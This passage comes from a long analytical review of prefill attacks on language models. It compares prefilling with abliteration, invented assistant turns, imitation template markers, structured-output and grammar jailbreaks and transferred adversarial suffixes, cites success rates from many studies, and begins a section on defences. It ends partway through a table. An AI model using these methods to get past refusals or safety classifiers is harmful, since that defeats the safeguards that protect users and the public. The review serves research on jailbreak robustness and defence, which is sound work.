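Someone who has the weights doesn't need prefilling to get around refusals. They can edit the parameters instead, with a method called abliteration that weakens the part of the model's internal state linked to refusing. They can also download a copy that someone else has already edited. Struppek and colleagues compared public copies of this kind with the original models under prefill attacks, and had GPT-5.2 choose the clearer, more complete and more detailed of two answers to each request:

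| Model | Prefill, any strategy | Edited weights, 5 attempts | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | At least 99% | 98.3% | Prefill, in 86.9% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 97.2% | 91.6% | Edited weights, in 85.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 75.4% | 78.2% | Edited weights, in 92.2% |

The success rates are similar, but the edited models reached them in only five attempts. On Qwen3-Next, the edited models also gave much better answers. Even with the prefill written specifically for Qwen3-Next Thinking, GPT-5.2 preferred the prefilled answer in only 28.5% of cases.

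GPT-OSS is the exception, and it isn't clear why. Abliteration may have damaged the model, since it can reduce general ability. The selection of answers may also have favored prefilling. For each request, the comparison used the answer the judges rated most helpful, giving priority to longer answers, and prefilling had more attempts to choose from. Struppek and colleagues call this comparison preliminary.

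For most people who run their own models, prefilling adds convenience more than new ability. It takes a few lines of code and works on the day a model comes out, before anyone has published an edited copy. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model performs normally on everything else. But a developer who made an open-weight model fully resistant to prefills would still have to deal with edited copies. The FAR.AI team used one to write most of its prefills.

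Prefilling matters more to someone who uses an open-weight model on another company's server. They can't edit the weights, but may still be able to write the start of the reply, as the test of DeepSeek V4 Flash shows.

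## How much do prefill attacks gain against closed models?

Only the developer has the weights of a closed model, so an attacker can't edit the model and has to send every attempt through an API. The developer may reject prefills, filter replies or close the attacker's account. For this attacker, the gain from prefilling is the success rate with a prefill minus that of the best attack that doesn't need one. To measure it, a study has to use the same requests, judge and number of attempts in both conditions. Each of the best-known tests fails to match at least one of these, and the gain varies widely between models.

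### Claude models from 2023 and 2024

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, attacked six Claude models while Anthropic's API still accepted prefills. Against other developers' models, they mainly used random search, a simpler relative of GCG. Random search changes a few neighbouring tokens in a suffix and keeps the change if it makes "Sure" more likely as the first token of the reply. The search needs token probabilities, which OpenAI's API returned but Anthropic's did not.

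They tried to get around this in two ways, by reusing a suffix that random search had found on GPT-4 and by prefilling an opening that agreed to the request and named it. Both attacks also used a prompt template, a long list of rules that specified how the reply should begin and banned common refusal phrases. The test set was 50 harmful requests, and an attack succeeded only if GPT-4, as the judge, scored the reply 10 out of 10.

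| Model | Template and suffix from GPT-4 | Template and prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100%, with several judging errors |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

On four of the six models, an attacker without prefill access would have matched the prefill attack or missed only one or two of the 50 requests. On Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, the borrowed suffix never worked, so of the two attacks, only prefilling succeeded. Prefilling also removed the need to search for a suffix on GPT-4.

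The 100% success rates depend on repeated attempts. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to ten restarts on Claude 2.0, each of which samples a new reply. If a single attempt has a 37% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. Claude 2.1 took 100 restarts, and with that many, a 4.5% chance per attempt is enough to reach 99%. GPT-4 also rated several harmless replies from Claude 2.1 as jailbreaks, so the true success rate on that model is probably below 100%, though the paper's figures don't show by how much.

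Anthropic had given the researchers free evaluation access to Claude, so their results don't show whether an ordinary customer could have sent so many harmful requests before losing the account.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. OpenAI's models of the same period didn't offer prefilling but were still vulnerable. The attack success rate on GPT-4o was also 100% with a customised template and random search.

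### The same words in the prompt and in the reply

Both columns of that table include the template, so they don't show what a prefill does alone. Li and colleagues tested prefills alone on six models that accepted them: DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek V3 is an open-weight model, but the attack used only what an API offers, as it did for the others. They used all 520 requests from AdvBench, while the earlier study used 50 of them.

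Their simplest attack prefilled every response with the same short phrase of agreement. According to a model judge, it succeeded on 57% of requests to DeepSeek V3 and 91% to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 4% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one of two control conditions, the attacker asked for the opening in the prompt instead of writing it into the reply. This succeeded in 0.2% to 1.2% of cases. The model could read the same words either way, so their position in the assistant's turn accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

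The other control, a prefill unrelated to the request, succeeded in 1% to 8% of cases. As with the garbled openings in the FAR.AI study, filling the positions where a refusal would normally begin was not enough.

The 4% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is within the range for irrelevant prefills. On that model, the phrase of agreement may have contributed nothing.

However, the first control is a weak version of an attack through the prompt. It only asks for an opening, whereas the template in the 2024 study also bans refusals and lays out the rest of the answer. That template alone reached 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, slightly more than the fixed prefill did in this study, although the requests and judges differed. The control shows that an opening works far better in the reply than in the prompt, but an attacker limited to the prompt might still have succeeded.

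### Refined prefills and rewritten requests

Li and colleagues also tested a more elaborate attack, in which a second model revises the prefill based on the request, the current prefill and the target model's last reply. Its instructions suggest role-play and appeals to logic and authority. A judge model checks each reply, and the process repeats until the judge marks one as a success or the attack reaches its limit.

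They compared the prefills with two existing attacks that change only the user's message. PAIR uses a second model in much the same way, but to revise the prompt. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it inside a made-up scenario. The table gives the attack success rates according to the model judge:

| Model | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Fixed prefill | Refined prefill | ReNeLLM and fixed prefill | ReNeLLM and refined prefill |
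|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 46% | 82% | 57% | >99% | 92% | >99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42% | 76% | 49% | 88% | 91% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 39% | 73% | 37% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 90% | 91% | >99% | 96% | >99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | 64% | 4% | 12% | 74% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 38% | 12% | 23% | 73% | 77% |

These figures are from the paper's first version, published in April 2025. An August 2025 revision extended the study to 14 models and added methods for detecting the attack, so its results may differ.

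The fixed prefill beat ReNeLLM only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about one percentage point, so an attacker limited to one simple method would usually have done better to rewrite the request. The refined prefill beat ReNeLLM on the four models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI but did much worse than ReNeLLM on the two Claude models.

PAIR and the refined prefill are the most similar attacks in the table, since in both a second model learns from failed attempts. The main difference is that the second model changes the prompt in PAIR and the prefill in the other attack. On the four models outside the Claude family, the refined prefill succeeded about twice as often as PAIR. It also did better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 23% against 12%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, PAIR was ahead by ten percentage points, so whatever made that model resist prefills protected it less against changes to the prompt.

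### What a prefill adds to another attack

The strongest evidence that prefilling helped against Claude comes from the combined attacks. Adding the fixed prefill to ReNeLLM raised its success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 38% to 73%, although the prefill alone succeeded only 12% of the time. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding it raised the rate from 64% to 74%.

The increases in percentage points are hard to compare because ReNeLLM had much less room to improve on some models than on others. One can instead ask what share of its failures disappeared:

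| Model | ReNeLLM's failures | Failures after adding the fixed prefill | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.5% | 7.6% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.7% | 9.2% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 27.1% | 12.9% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.4% | 4.3% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.4% | 25.6% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 27.3% | 56% |

With the prefill added, five of the six models each complied with a little over half of the requests they had previously resisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the five, although it strongly resisted the prefill alone. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still complied with more than a quarter of the requests it had previously resisted.

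A plausible explanation is that the two changes remove different obstacles. ReNeLLM disguises the request, so the model is less likely to recognise it as harmful, and the prefill makes a refusal less likely at the start of the reply. A Claude model that receives the plain request is likely to refuse even after the prefilled words. When the request is disguised, a refusal may be less certain, and a prefilled phrase of agreement can be enough to make the model comply. Li and colleagues offer a similar account, but outside researchers could not inspect the Claude models to confirm it.

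This also helps reconcile the 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the 100% that Andriushchenko and colleagues found. Their headline attack combined a prefill with a template that already pushed the model towards compliance. They also allowed restarts and used fewer requests and a different judge. The model may also have changed, since the later study used the October 2024 version.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

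The refined prefill had the advantage of repeated attempts as well as better wording. Li and colleagues describe the fixed prefill as a single attempt, whereas the refinement continues until a prefill works. The first version of their paper doesn't state the limit on the number of rounds.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fixed prefill succeeded 12.1% of the time. Two independent attempts with that chance would succeed at least once 22.8% of the time, and the refined prefill's success rate was 22.7%. The next table extends the calculation to three other models:

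| Model | Fixed prefill | Refined prefill | Independent attempts needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | About 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% | About 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% | About 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% | 2 |

The calculation overstates how much plain repetition would help because it treats every request as equally difficult, when some might fail every time with the fixed wording. Still, repeating the fixed prefill a few times could account for much of the improvement. A fair test would have sent the fixed prefill as many times as the refined one.

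Comparisons between prefilling and the other attacks have the same problem. PAIR also stops when it succeeds, and its limit on attempts may differ from the limit for refined prefills. An attacker pays for each request to a closed model and risks attracting attention with each failure, so an attack that works in two attempts is better than one that needs twenty, even if both have the same final success rate.

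The judge is another source of uncertainty, because the paper doesn't name the model that scored the replies or say whether the same model decided when to stop the refinement. If one model did both, its false positives would have accumulated over the rounds and favoured the refined prefill over the fixed one. They could hardly explain the difference between 57% and more than 99%, but they could easily matter for the small gains on Claude.

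### Claude's truncated replies

During the refined attack, Claude's replies often stopped after a few words. Li and colleagues suggest that a separate filter may have detected harmful content and ended them.

If they are right, the low success rates on Claude measure the whole service rather than the model's training. The model might have been as likely as DeepSeek V3 to continue a harmful opening, but the filter stopped it before it wrote enough for the judge to count the attack as a success. In that case, attacks on the same model without the filter could succeed much more often.

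Alternatively, the model may have ended the reply itself. A model can produce its end-of-text token at any point, and stopping after a few words lets it avoid continuing a harmful answer without writing a refusal. The published success rates don't separate the two explanations. An API normally reports why a reply ended, so a record of those reasons might have shown which one was correct.

The ReNeLLM results are also consistent with a filter. A filter that reads the conversation can recognise a plain harmful request with a prefill that agrees to it more easily than a request inside a fictional scenario. But the model's own training could produce the same pattern, because the disguise hides the request from the model too. Whichever mechanism stopped the replies, the strongest combination still succeeded on 86% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

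### Trend Micro's tests of 2026

Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, published results for newer models in April 2026. The tests used Trend Micro's AI Scanner, a commercial product that checks models for weaknesses, and the post recommends it. Trend Micro therefore has an interest in showing that the attack is a widespread problem, although the success rates it reports are low.

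The scanner used 14 variants of the attack to try to get each model either to write malicious code or to reveal its system prompt. Each model received 420 probes, each a single attempt with one variant and one request. According to the post, there were 30 requests for each aim, which would make 840 probes if every variant had been used with every request. The total of 420 fits only if there were 30 requests altogether or if each variant was used with half of the 60.

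Seven models accepted a message list that ended with an assistant message:

| Model | Route | Successful probes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's Vertex AI | 66 of 420 | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google's Vertex AI | 35 of 420 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 14 of 420 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 13 of 420 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft's Azure | 6 of 420 | 1.4% |
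| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Self-hosted | 3 of 420 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft's Azure | 2 of 420 | 0.5% |

Three more models returned an error, so the attack never reached them: Claude Opus 4.6 on Vertex AI, and DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon Bedrock. The post gives the total as 11 models, but its results table has only ten.

The rates look much lower than those in other studies partly because they count probes rather than requests. If the scanner tried 30 requests in 14 variants each, the 66 successes on Gemini could mean that at least one variant worked for as few as five requests (17%) or for all 30. Qwen3-32B gives an idea of how much the measure can matter. Its rate here was 3.3%, but in the FAR.AI study at least one prefill worked on about 97% of requests to it. The requests and judges also differed, but 15.7% is still not good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash resists prefills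 well.

The tests don't measure how much prefilling helped, because the post reports no run without a prefill. Many of the variants also did more than prefill. The most successful group assigned the model a persona and added an invented assistant message, in which it agreed to answer everything, before the request and the prefill. On GPT-4o-mini, two of 420 attempts succeeded. Both used a variant that presented the harmful request as text to repeat, and they might well have succeeded without the prefill.

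Some of the successes were also minor. One example of malicious code only makes a web page display a message, like an exercise from an introductory security course. Another reply revealed the system prompt but surrounded it with settings the model had made up. The post doesn't explain how the scanner decided whether a probe had succeeded.

### Accepted is not the same as continued

In Do's table, an API "accepts" a prefill if it doesn't return an error. The server may still have treated the prefill as a finished message and opened a new turn, as in the rivers example.

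Some evidence suggests that this happened with GPT-4o on Azure. In one published example, the prefill opens a JSON object and begins a field called "response". GPT-4o's text starts with another opening brace and a field called "script". A model continuing the prefill would have filled in the open field. We would expect a second object if the model treated the first as a finished message.

Li and colleagues had reported a year earlier that OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo, including GPT-4o, did not support prefilling. Do, who obtained the GPT-4o results through a proxy to Azure, says OpenAI's own API also blocks it. The post attributes the low rates on GPT-4o-mini to robust safety training. But if Azure or the proxy started a new turn instead of continuing the prefilled text, the test was not a real prefill attack, and the 0.5% rate doesn't show how the model would respond to one.

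The same question applies to the self-hosted results, because servers such as vLLM open a new turn by default and the post doesn't say whether the researchers changed that setting.

The Vertex AI results, for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are more likely to come from real prefills. Anthropic supported prefilling on Claude models before 4.6, and Gemini 2.0 continued prefills in the 2025 study. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also have the two highest rates in the table, as one would expect if some of the other models had received only an ordinary assistant message.

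OpenAI's reason for blocking prefills suggests that the company expected them to give attackers a real advantage. When a developer asked for the feature on OpenAI's forum, an engineer replied that it was useful for writing prompts but that "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". The comment is informal and includes no figures, but it has some value as evidence because OpenAI can prefill its own models and outside researchers mostly can't.

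### When the developer runs the test

A developer can prefill any of its own models, even if its public API doesn't allow prefilling. Some developers publish safety test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. To judge whether a prefill result in a system card applies to the public service, a reader needs to know which version of the model the developer tested and whether customers can prefill that version.

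The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) shows why the version matters. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to vetted partners who defend important software, while Fable 5 was for general use and had extra classifiers. The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, using Claude's output to copy it, and building advanced AI systems.

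When a request triggers one of these classifiers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On the API, the request fails by default and the developer receives a reason for the refusal. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead.

This greatly affects what a user can get. On tests such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity because its classifiers kept routing the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose which of the two configurations to use for each test, and gave some outside evaluators versions that weren't trained to refuse harmful requests.

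A prefill test on Mythos 5 would therefore measure the model's training without Fable 5's extra safeguards. Even if the model continued harmful openings more readily than its predecessors, ordinary customers could not exploit that by prefilling, because Anthropic withdrew the feature before releasing either configuration. For requests in the areas that the classifiers cover, an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers. Customers could exploit a similar weakness in older models that still accept prefills, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

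Developers can also use prefills to study behaviour unrelated to jailbreaks, for example by starting a reply with a mistake or an unauthorised action and checking whether the model corrects itself. A model that carries on has a weakness, but the test doesn't measure how often attacks succeed on harmful requests.

A weakness that customers can't exploit could still matter if someone stole the model. Anthropic considers it possible that a well-resourced state could get access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anyone with the weights could prefill the model or edit out its refusals, as they could with an open-weight model.

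## Can an attacker get the same effect without prefill access?

An attacker who can't prefill must get the opening words into the reply another way, or get the model to comply without them. Of the several substitutes researchers have tested, the simplest is a sentence in the user's message, which anyone can type. The closest to a prefill is a constraint on the output format, which can fix the opening words just as firmly but requires an API that accepts such constraints.

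### Asking for the opening in the prompt

An attacker without prefill access can use the user message to tell the model how to begin its reply. Wei and colleagues call this prefix injection. Their attacker had only a chat interface and couldn't change the system prompt or the message history. If the model writes the requested words, its reply so far is the same as if the attacker had prefilled them, but the model can refuse to write them.

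Prefix injection alone worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3, but it worked much better when combined with other changes to the prompt. One of these, refusal suppression, forbids the words that refusals usually contain. Alone, it worked on 25% of requests to GPT-4 and 16% to Claude. When Wei and colleagues used both and also encoded the request, the rates were 56% for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude. Their strongest combination reached 94% and 81% on the original 32 requests, and 93% and 87% on another 317. They labelled the replies by hand, so these figures don't depend on an automated judge, but both models date from early 2023.

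The best direct comparison with prefilling comes from a control condition in Li and colleagues' study. Asking the model to start its response with a given opening succeeded at most 1.2% of the time, while prefilling that opening succeeded 4% to 91% of the time.

### Likelier and guaranteed openings

In the earlier worked example, the model complied 65% of the time after the target opening and 2% of the time after any other. If a prompt raises the chance of the target opening to only 10%, the model complies 8.3% of the time overall, compared with 65% with a prefill.

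Repeated attempts can make up much of the difference. If each attempt has an 8.3% chance of success, eight independent attempts have about an even chance of at least one success. On a hosted service, though, the attacker would fail about 11 times on average before the first success, and the provider could notice.

Retrying also works only if the replies vary. Under greedy decoding, raising the chance of "Sure" from 1% to 10% doesn't change the output if another word is still more likely. Prefilling avoids both problems because it guarantees the opening.

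### Invented assistant turns

If an API accepts assistant messages that the model never wrote, an attacker can invent a conversation in which the model has already begun to cooperate. This puts the attacker's words in the assistant role, as a prefill does, but the conversation ends with a user message, so the template opens a new assistant turn and the model writes the first token.

Arif, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *One Word at a Time*, compared this directly with prefilling on 21 open-weight models and 520 harmful requests. In their invented conversations, the assistant has given a series of one-word answers related to the harmful request, and the user then asks for details. They also tested a version in which the model writes the one-word answers itself, which needs only user messages, and a version that adds a prefill to the invented turns. The table shows seven of the models:

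| Model | Prefill | User messages only | Invented turns | Invented turns and prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 60% | 96% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 51% | 78% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 72% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 25% | 55% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44% | 14% | 23% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 25% | 30% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 84% | 2% | 3% | 91% |

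Invented turns beat the prefill on 12 of the 21 models, but the comparison favours them. They count as successful if any of three sets of one-word answers works, whereas the prefill is tried only once. Four of the 12 wins are by less than four percentage points, which the extra attempts could easily explain. Arif and colleagues also chose the number of invented answers and the wording of the final question by testing on two of the 21 models. That question is worded differently from the request in the prefill condition.

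The comparison is clearer on the three largest models, where the prefill did far better each time despite having fewer attempts. The version that needs only user messages beat the prefill on just one of the 21 models, Qwen3-4B.

Adding invented turns to a prefill raised its success rate on 16 models, by up to 44.6 percentage points. Both conditions had one attempt, so the invented turns have an effect beyond that of the prefilled opening. In Llama-3.1-8B, the internal signals associated with refusal weakened as the number of one-word answers grew, much as they do while a model reads a prefill.

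Anthropic's API still accepts invented turns, but the study didn't test closed models, so its results don't show how well such turns would work there.

### Text that looks like template markers

A chat template works properly only if the server can distinguish its own markers from text a user has typed. If the server converts a user's typed copy of a marker into the real one, the user can create a turn boundary. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) proposes this as a way for someone with only a web interface to invent earlier assistant turns, which API callers can write directly.

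Typing imitation markers into an ordinary chat product doesn't quite produce a prefill, because the template still adds the real markers that close a message and open a new assistant turn after the user's text. If a user typed the rivers request, some imitation markers and `{"rivers": [`, the half-written JSON would become a finished message in the conversation history, as it does when software adds a blank user turn.

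A real prefill also requires the attacker to control the end of the string. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes this control in its message overflow attack, where the user's text continues past the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This is prefilling, and the paper counts earlier prefill attacks as message overflow attacks.

They also tested leaving out all the markers. This doesn't supply any opening words, but the model no longer sees the chat format in which it learned to refuse. The table gives success rates on 520 requests, according to the automated judge Llama Guard 2:

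| Model | Plain request | Markers removed | Stock opening prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4% | 40% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 56% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 13% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 77% | 51% |

Prefilling worked better than removing the markers on the four open-weight models, but worse on GPT-3.5. On Llama-3, replacing the template with another model's hardly worked, with success rates of 0.2% and 1.5% for the two replacements tried. The model apparently refused as long as the text looked like some kind of chat.

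Removing the markers rarely helps an attacker who can't prefill, because it requires an interface that accepts text without a template, and such an interface usually allows prefilling too. Jiang and colleagues couldn't test marker removal on Claude or Gemini because those APIs didn't allow it.

Later work applies the same idea to AI agents, which read web pages, files and the output of other programs. In *ChatInject* (2025), the attacker places imitation markers, sometimes with an invented conversation, in material that someone else's agent will read, so the attacker needs no access to the API. The attacker also wants something different, which is for the agent to follow new instructions, not necessarily to answer a harmful request.

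There seems to be no measured comparison between imitation markers typed into a chat product and a prefill on the same model.

### Output formats that force particular words

Anthropic recommends structured output as a replacement for several common uses of prefilling. The caller supplies a schema, which specifies the reply's format. At each step, the server assigns zero probability to every token that would make the reply invalid. If only one token is valid, the model has to output it, however low its original probability.

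For the rivers request, the schema could require an object with a single field called "rivers" that contains a list. Apart from spacing, the reply then has to begin with `{"rivers": [`, the same characters that the developer prefilled in the earlier examples. A schema can also allow only one value for a field, which forces the model to write that exact text. The caller can therefore dictate a whole sentence, which doesn't have to be at the beginning of the reply.

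Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, used fixed text of this kind to attack GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The user's message was harmless, while the schema contained the harmful request and an opening that agreed to it. Over five sets of requests, the attack succeeded 95.8% of the time on average, compared with about 21% when the same requests were sent plainly. OpenAI's API doesn't accept prefills for GPT-4o, yet the attack raised that model's success rate on AdvBench requests from 1.2% to 100%.

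This attack does everything a prefill does, and the server also blocks the end-of-text token until the reply satisfies the schema. The model therefore can't stop after a few words, as Claude may have done in the tests by Li and colleagues, but it can still fill the remaining fields with harmless content. In a case study of Phi-3.5-MoE, requiring JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal. Adding the fixed text eliminated direct refusals, but safe continuations remained likely.

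Zhang and colleagues discuss how their method resembles prefilling but don't compare the two experimentally. They also left out Claude because Anthropic's API had no comparable feature when they ran their tests. Anthropic has since added one, so the lack of Claude results matters more now.

### What a provider can see in a schema

The schema is a separate part of the request, and the provider can check it before the model writes anything. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama Guard check the schema, the average success rate of the fixed-text attack fell from 95.8% to 7.9%. A provider can check a prefill too, but prefills are free text with many legitimate forms. Most schemas need only field names and short labels, so a fixed sentence that agrees to a harmful request is easy to notice in a schema.

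Inspection works less well if the harmful request isn't in the schema. A second attack in the same study splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a guard and 75.8% of the time when another instance of GPT-4o checked both parts together. The attack works mainly by disguising the request, so it is more like a rewritten prompt than a prefill.

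A schema doesn't have to contain harmful text. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, asked models for malicious programs and used a standard Python grammar to require that the reply be valid Python. A sentence such as "I can't help with that" isn't valid Python, so the models couldn't refuse in the usual way.

They tested five models, including GPT-5, through commercial APIs on two sets of 182 and 320 requests. The grammar raised the average success rate from 22.0% to 67.4%. On a stricter measure, which requires the code to do what the user requested, the rate rose from 11.0% to 36.6%. The difference suggests many replies had a harmful purpose but didn't work as requested.

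In terms of the earlier equation, this attack removes most of the openings that lead to a refusal and lets the model pick from the rest, rather than choosing the opening itself. The grammar also applies to the whole reply, so it can prevent the model from closing a block of Python code and refusing in English. A caller who only prefills the start of the block can't prevent this.

The models could still avoid complying. GPT-5 often wrote `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. When Zhang, Lu and Li ruled this out with a slightly stricter grammar, the success rate on one set of requests rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. They didn't test a prefill on the same requests.

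Callers can still fix tokens if a provider replaces prefilling with structured output. The provider is more likely to spot an attack that relies on fixed harmful text, but checking the schema won't reveal an attack whose schema is harmless.

### Suffixes from an open model

To use a suffix attack on a closed model, an attacker can run the search on an open-weight model and send the finished suffix in an ordinary user message. The suffix then has to affect a model it wasn't designed for.

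In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B with 25 requests succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It did better than suffixes from older methods on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash, but its success rates there were low. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the suffix worked so well on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

More recent figures come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attacks in this study try to take over an agent, so the rates aren't comparable with those for harmful requests, but they show how much of a suffix's effect carries over. The researchers optimised suffixes on Qwen3-4B, either for one task or for many:

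| Model | Suffix for one task | Suffix for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The suffixes kept much of their effect within the Qwen family but lost most of it on Gemini. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found the same pattern among open-weight models trained to resist such attacks. A stronger version of GCG, which also uses the source model's training checkpoints, produced a suffix that succeeded 63.9% of the time on a closely related Llama model. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models never worked on that target, and neither did one from standard GCG.

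A suffix that works on many requests may not work on many models. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised each suffix for a single request, and most worked on at least 2% of the 741 requests they tried, but this result was on the model they had used for the search. Combining several source models may help suffixes transfer. *SALSA* (2026) trains a program on suffixes from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to produce new suffixes, and reports that these remain effective on GPT-4o. A competing method's success on GPT-4o depended heavily on which models had supplied the suffixes.

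None of these tests includes a prefill. The closest comparison is still Andriushchenko and colleagues' test on older Claude models, which used a suffix from GPT-4 rather than from an open-weight model. The suffix nearly matched the prefill on four models and never worked on the other two.

### The substitutes compared

| Substitute | Access needed | Control over the opening | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
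| Asking for the opening | A user message | The model may decline to write it | Much weaker than a prefill in the control by Li and colleagues; stronger with other prompt changes |
| Invented assistant turns | Control of the message list | None directly; the conversation favours compliance | Better than a prefill on 12 of 21 open-weight models, with three attempts against one; much worse on the largest (Arif and colleagues) |
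| Imitation template markers | A server that treats typed markers as real | None directly in a normal chat product | No direct comparison found |
| No template markers | An interface that accepts text without a template | None | Worse than a prefill on four open-weight models, better on GPT-3.5 (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Fixed text in a schema | An API with structured output | Guaranteed | 95.8% average success, or 7.9% when a guard checks the schema (Zhang and colleagues); no direct comparison |
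| An ordinary code grammar | An API that accepts grammars | Rules out most refusals but doesn't choose the opening | Average success up from 22.0% to 67.4% (Zhang, Lu and Li); no direct comparison |
| A suffix from an open model | An open-weight model for the search, then a user message | Likelier if the suffix transfers | Often weak across model families; no direct comparison on recent closed models |

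## Which defences work against prefill attacks?

A provider that runs a closed model can stop prefill attacks by rejecting prefills. A provider that wants to keep prefilling can monitor the model's internal state as it writes, or train it to resume refusing after a harmful prefill, and both have worked well in small tests. A developer who releases a model's weights can rely only on training, which a user can undo with a little more training.

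Struppek and colleagues note that closed models typically rely on external defences, while open-weight models depend mainly on safeguards inside the model. The deployments that a defence protects therefore depend on who has to run it:

| Defence | Who runs it | Protects a hosted model? | Protects downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting prefills | The API provider | Yes | No |
| Filters on the prompt, prefill or reply | The provider or its customer | Partly | Only if the user installs them |
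| Example conversations in the prompt | Whoever builds the prompt | Partly | Only if the user includes them |
| Monitoring or correcting internal states | Whoever runs the model | Yes, in small tests | Only if the user turns it on |
| Training | The model's developer | Depends on the method | Until the user retrains the model |

### Rejecting or checking the prefill

An API can block prefilling by returning an error when the message list ends with an assistant message, so the model has to write its own opening. In the earlier worked example, this lowers the probability of the target opening from 1 back to 0.01, and overall compliance from 65% to 2.6%. The rule applies whatever the prefill says, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the prefill.

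A rule against prefilling doesn't change what the model does after the opening words of a response. If a suffix or an output schema produces the same words, the model still complies 65% of the time. The rule also blocks every legitimate use of prefilling.

Harmful prefills are hard to filter out because the prefill in a simple attack is just a polite phrase, such as "Sure, here is", which could also introduce a list of rivers. In the August 2025 revision of their study, Li and colleagues found that conventional content filters gave limited protection, while a detector that examined the relationship between the prompt and the prefill was more effective. This makes sense because in an attack, the caller writes the model's agreement to a request it would normally refuse. The detector still has to recognise the request as harmful, so disguising the request would probably make the detector less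 effective.

A filter on the reply can catch harmful text whether the attacker used a prefill, a suffix or a rewritten request, but only once the model has started to write it.

### Why examples in the prompt were not enough

Language models can learn a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, without changes to their parameters. Xue and colleagues tested whether putting sample questions and answers before a harmful request could protect nine open-weight models against six-token prefills. The sample answers were plain refusals in one version, while in another they began by agreeing and then switched to refusing with a word such as "however".

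The table shows attack success rates for four of the models on two sets of requests, according to a model judge. The "however" columns use examples with varied wording:

| Model | AdvBench, no examples | Plain refusals | "However" | SorryBench, no examples | Plain refusals | "However" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
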